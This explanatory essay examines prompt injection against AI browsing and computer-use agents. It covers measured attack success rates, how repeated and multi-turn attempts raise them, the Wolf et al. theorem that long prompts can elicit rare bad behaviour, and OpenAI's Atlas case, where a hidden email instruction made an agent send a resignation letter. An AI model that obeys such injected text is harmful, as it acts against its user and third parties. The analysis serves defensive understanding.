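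Earlier results are similarly uneven. In 2025 Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. The attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and its successor Sonnet 4.5, and 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5. The later figure of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 comes from a test with different environments and attackers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models had become easier to manipulate.

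Safeguards outside the model made a larger difference than the choice of model. Anthropic's strongest safeguards for browsing combine a check on incoming text with a second check that blocks dangerous actions. With these on, one attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against Opus 5. The older Opus 4.8 was far safer with these safeguards than Opus 5 was without them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on that zero. But if attackers could break 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still include none of the breakable ones about 5% of the time (0.977<sup>129</sup>). The result is good evidence that successful attacks are rare in such scenarios, but it doesn't rule them out.

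### Many attempts

A low success rate offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying, as with the AI receptionist that remembers no previous conversations. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If the success rate per attempt is 0.1%, that chance is still 39%. Keeping it below 5% requires a rate of about 0.01%.

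Real attempts are less independent than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often very strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark broke through after different numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

After 100 attempts, the attacker had still failed in more than a third of cases. Some situations seem much harder to exploit than others, and repeating the attack in the harder ones achieves little. Opus 5 is a more extreme example. In computer use, 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about nine scenarios would have been broken.

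On average, 0.54% of attempts worked, but in one scenario 7.5% did. An owner who finds this weak task can give it to a person, but an attacker may find it first.

Real attackers usually have less freedom than Shade. Anthropic points out that they don't normally know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But attackers who can hold a conversation learn from each reply. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo tried to jailbreak GPT-5.2, its success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

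### A theorem about prompts

After Anthropic published the Opus 5 results, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might be able to separate trusted from untrusted text.

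*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt can bring it out.

Suppose a firm has two clerks, one polite and one rude, and the rude one writes only one letter in a million. Anyone guessing who wrote an unread letter would choose the polite clerk. But if the rude clerk is ten times as likely as the polite one to write each sentence in the letter, the odds in favour of the rude clerk rise tenfold with every sentence read. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1, so anyone asked to continue the letter would then continue it rudely.

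Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of this kind. Its output probabilities *P* are a weighted sum of a badly behaved component *P*₋ and a well-behaved one *P*₊:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊.

The weight *α* is how much of the model's unprompted behaviour comes from the bad component. They score behaviour from −1, very bad, to +1, very good, and assume that the bad component scores no higher than some negative number *γ* on average. Finally, *β* measures how easy the components are to tell apart. It is the least that each further sentence from the bad component adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in that component's favour. The theorem states that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, for any small *ε*, and that the number of sentences it needs is at most about

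(1/*β*) × [log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4].

In the clerks example, *α* is one in a million and *β* is log 10, or about 2.3. With *ε* = 0.01, the formula gives 8.6, so nine sentences are enough. If training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only three more sentences. Under the theorem, safer models therefore require longer prompts, but the length grows very slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer.

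Some common precautions also only force the attacker to write a longer prompt. If the developer puts instructions for good behaviour before the conversation, the extra length is proportional to the length of those instructions. If the system generates several answers and picks the best-behaved one, the extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. A model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so an attacker who spreads the attempt over a conversation has to write more in total.

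Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They could not separate the model's components, so they used a copy trained to behave badly in place of *P*₋. The theory predicted that the model would lose its good behaviour after about three sentences, which is roughly what happened. They also estimated that *β* was about five times smaller before the model's safety training, and they conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

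### What the theorem assumes

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the proof also requires a component that keeps behaving badly whatever text comes before it and stays distinguishable from the good component as the text grows. A model that occasionally produces a rude sentence by chance and then returns to normal may contain no such component. Nobody has shown whether the models of 2026 contain one for each behaviour that matters.

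The theorem also gives little indication of how easily an attacker will find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues built theirs with the help of a badly behaved copy of the model, which someone attacking a closed commercial model would have to approximate. The basic theorem assumes that the attacker writes everything the model reads, but in prompt injection the attacker's text is only part of the input, alongside the user's request and perhaps many harmless documents. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting the length of outside text could in principle keep the attacker below the number of sentences required.

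The proof assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed and that nothing else alters its output. Wolf and colleagues recommend controlling the model while it runs, for example by changing its internal calculations. The theorem also gives no reason to think an attacker could get past limits outside the model, such as a cap on refunds.

It also doesn't settle which of the two predictions is right. More capable models could be harder to manipulate because they understand better what their developers want, which would make *α* smaller. They could also be easier to manipulate because they can tell from fewer hints which character a text calls for, which would make *β* larger.

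### Fraud or technical flaw

In December 2025 OpenAI updated Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker the company had trained, which tested and improved each attack in a simulator before using it. One attack was an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed them and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI concluded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams and social engineering on the web.

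People have read this in two ways. One reading compares it with fraud and is fairly reassuring. Banks have never eliminated fraud, but they keep it low enough that people still use them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* goes further and defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering. On this view, developers should aim to make attacks rarer and more expensive, and the falling rates of 2026 count as success. The persuasion experiments partly support the comparison, since techniques that work on people also worked on models.

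The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and fraud misleading. People can learn to be more careful about fraud, which exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, but prompt injection works because the model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's, a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that finding and patching individual attacks doesn't change this underlying problem. He wants clearer limits on what such systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

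Both accounts can be true of the same attack. A forged email from a manager works on a person because it looks genuine. It may work on a model for the same reason, and also because the model treats text in an email as a command. Better judgement would help the model recognize the forgery, and separating instructions from data would help keep it from obeying the text, but neither remedy would replace the other.

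The comparison with fraud is weakest on scale. A phishing email can reach a million people, but they differ in experience and suspicion, and most delete it. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses. As Anthropic notes, one attack on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page, without the attacker choosing a victim. If 100,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.2% of the time, it will compromise about 200 of them. If the attack exploits a weakness all the copies share, it could compromise most of them. Different models may share weaknesses too. Some strategies in Gray Swan's competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

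Identical copies also help the defender. A bank has to train its clerks one at a time, and some will forget what they learned, but OpenAI trained a new version of its agent against the attacks it had found and gave that version to every Atlas user. A shared weakness is therefore most dangerous between the day an attacker discovers it and the day the developer replaces the model. This is why OpenAI wants its own automated attacker to find such weaknesses first.
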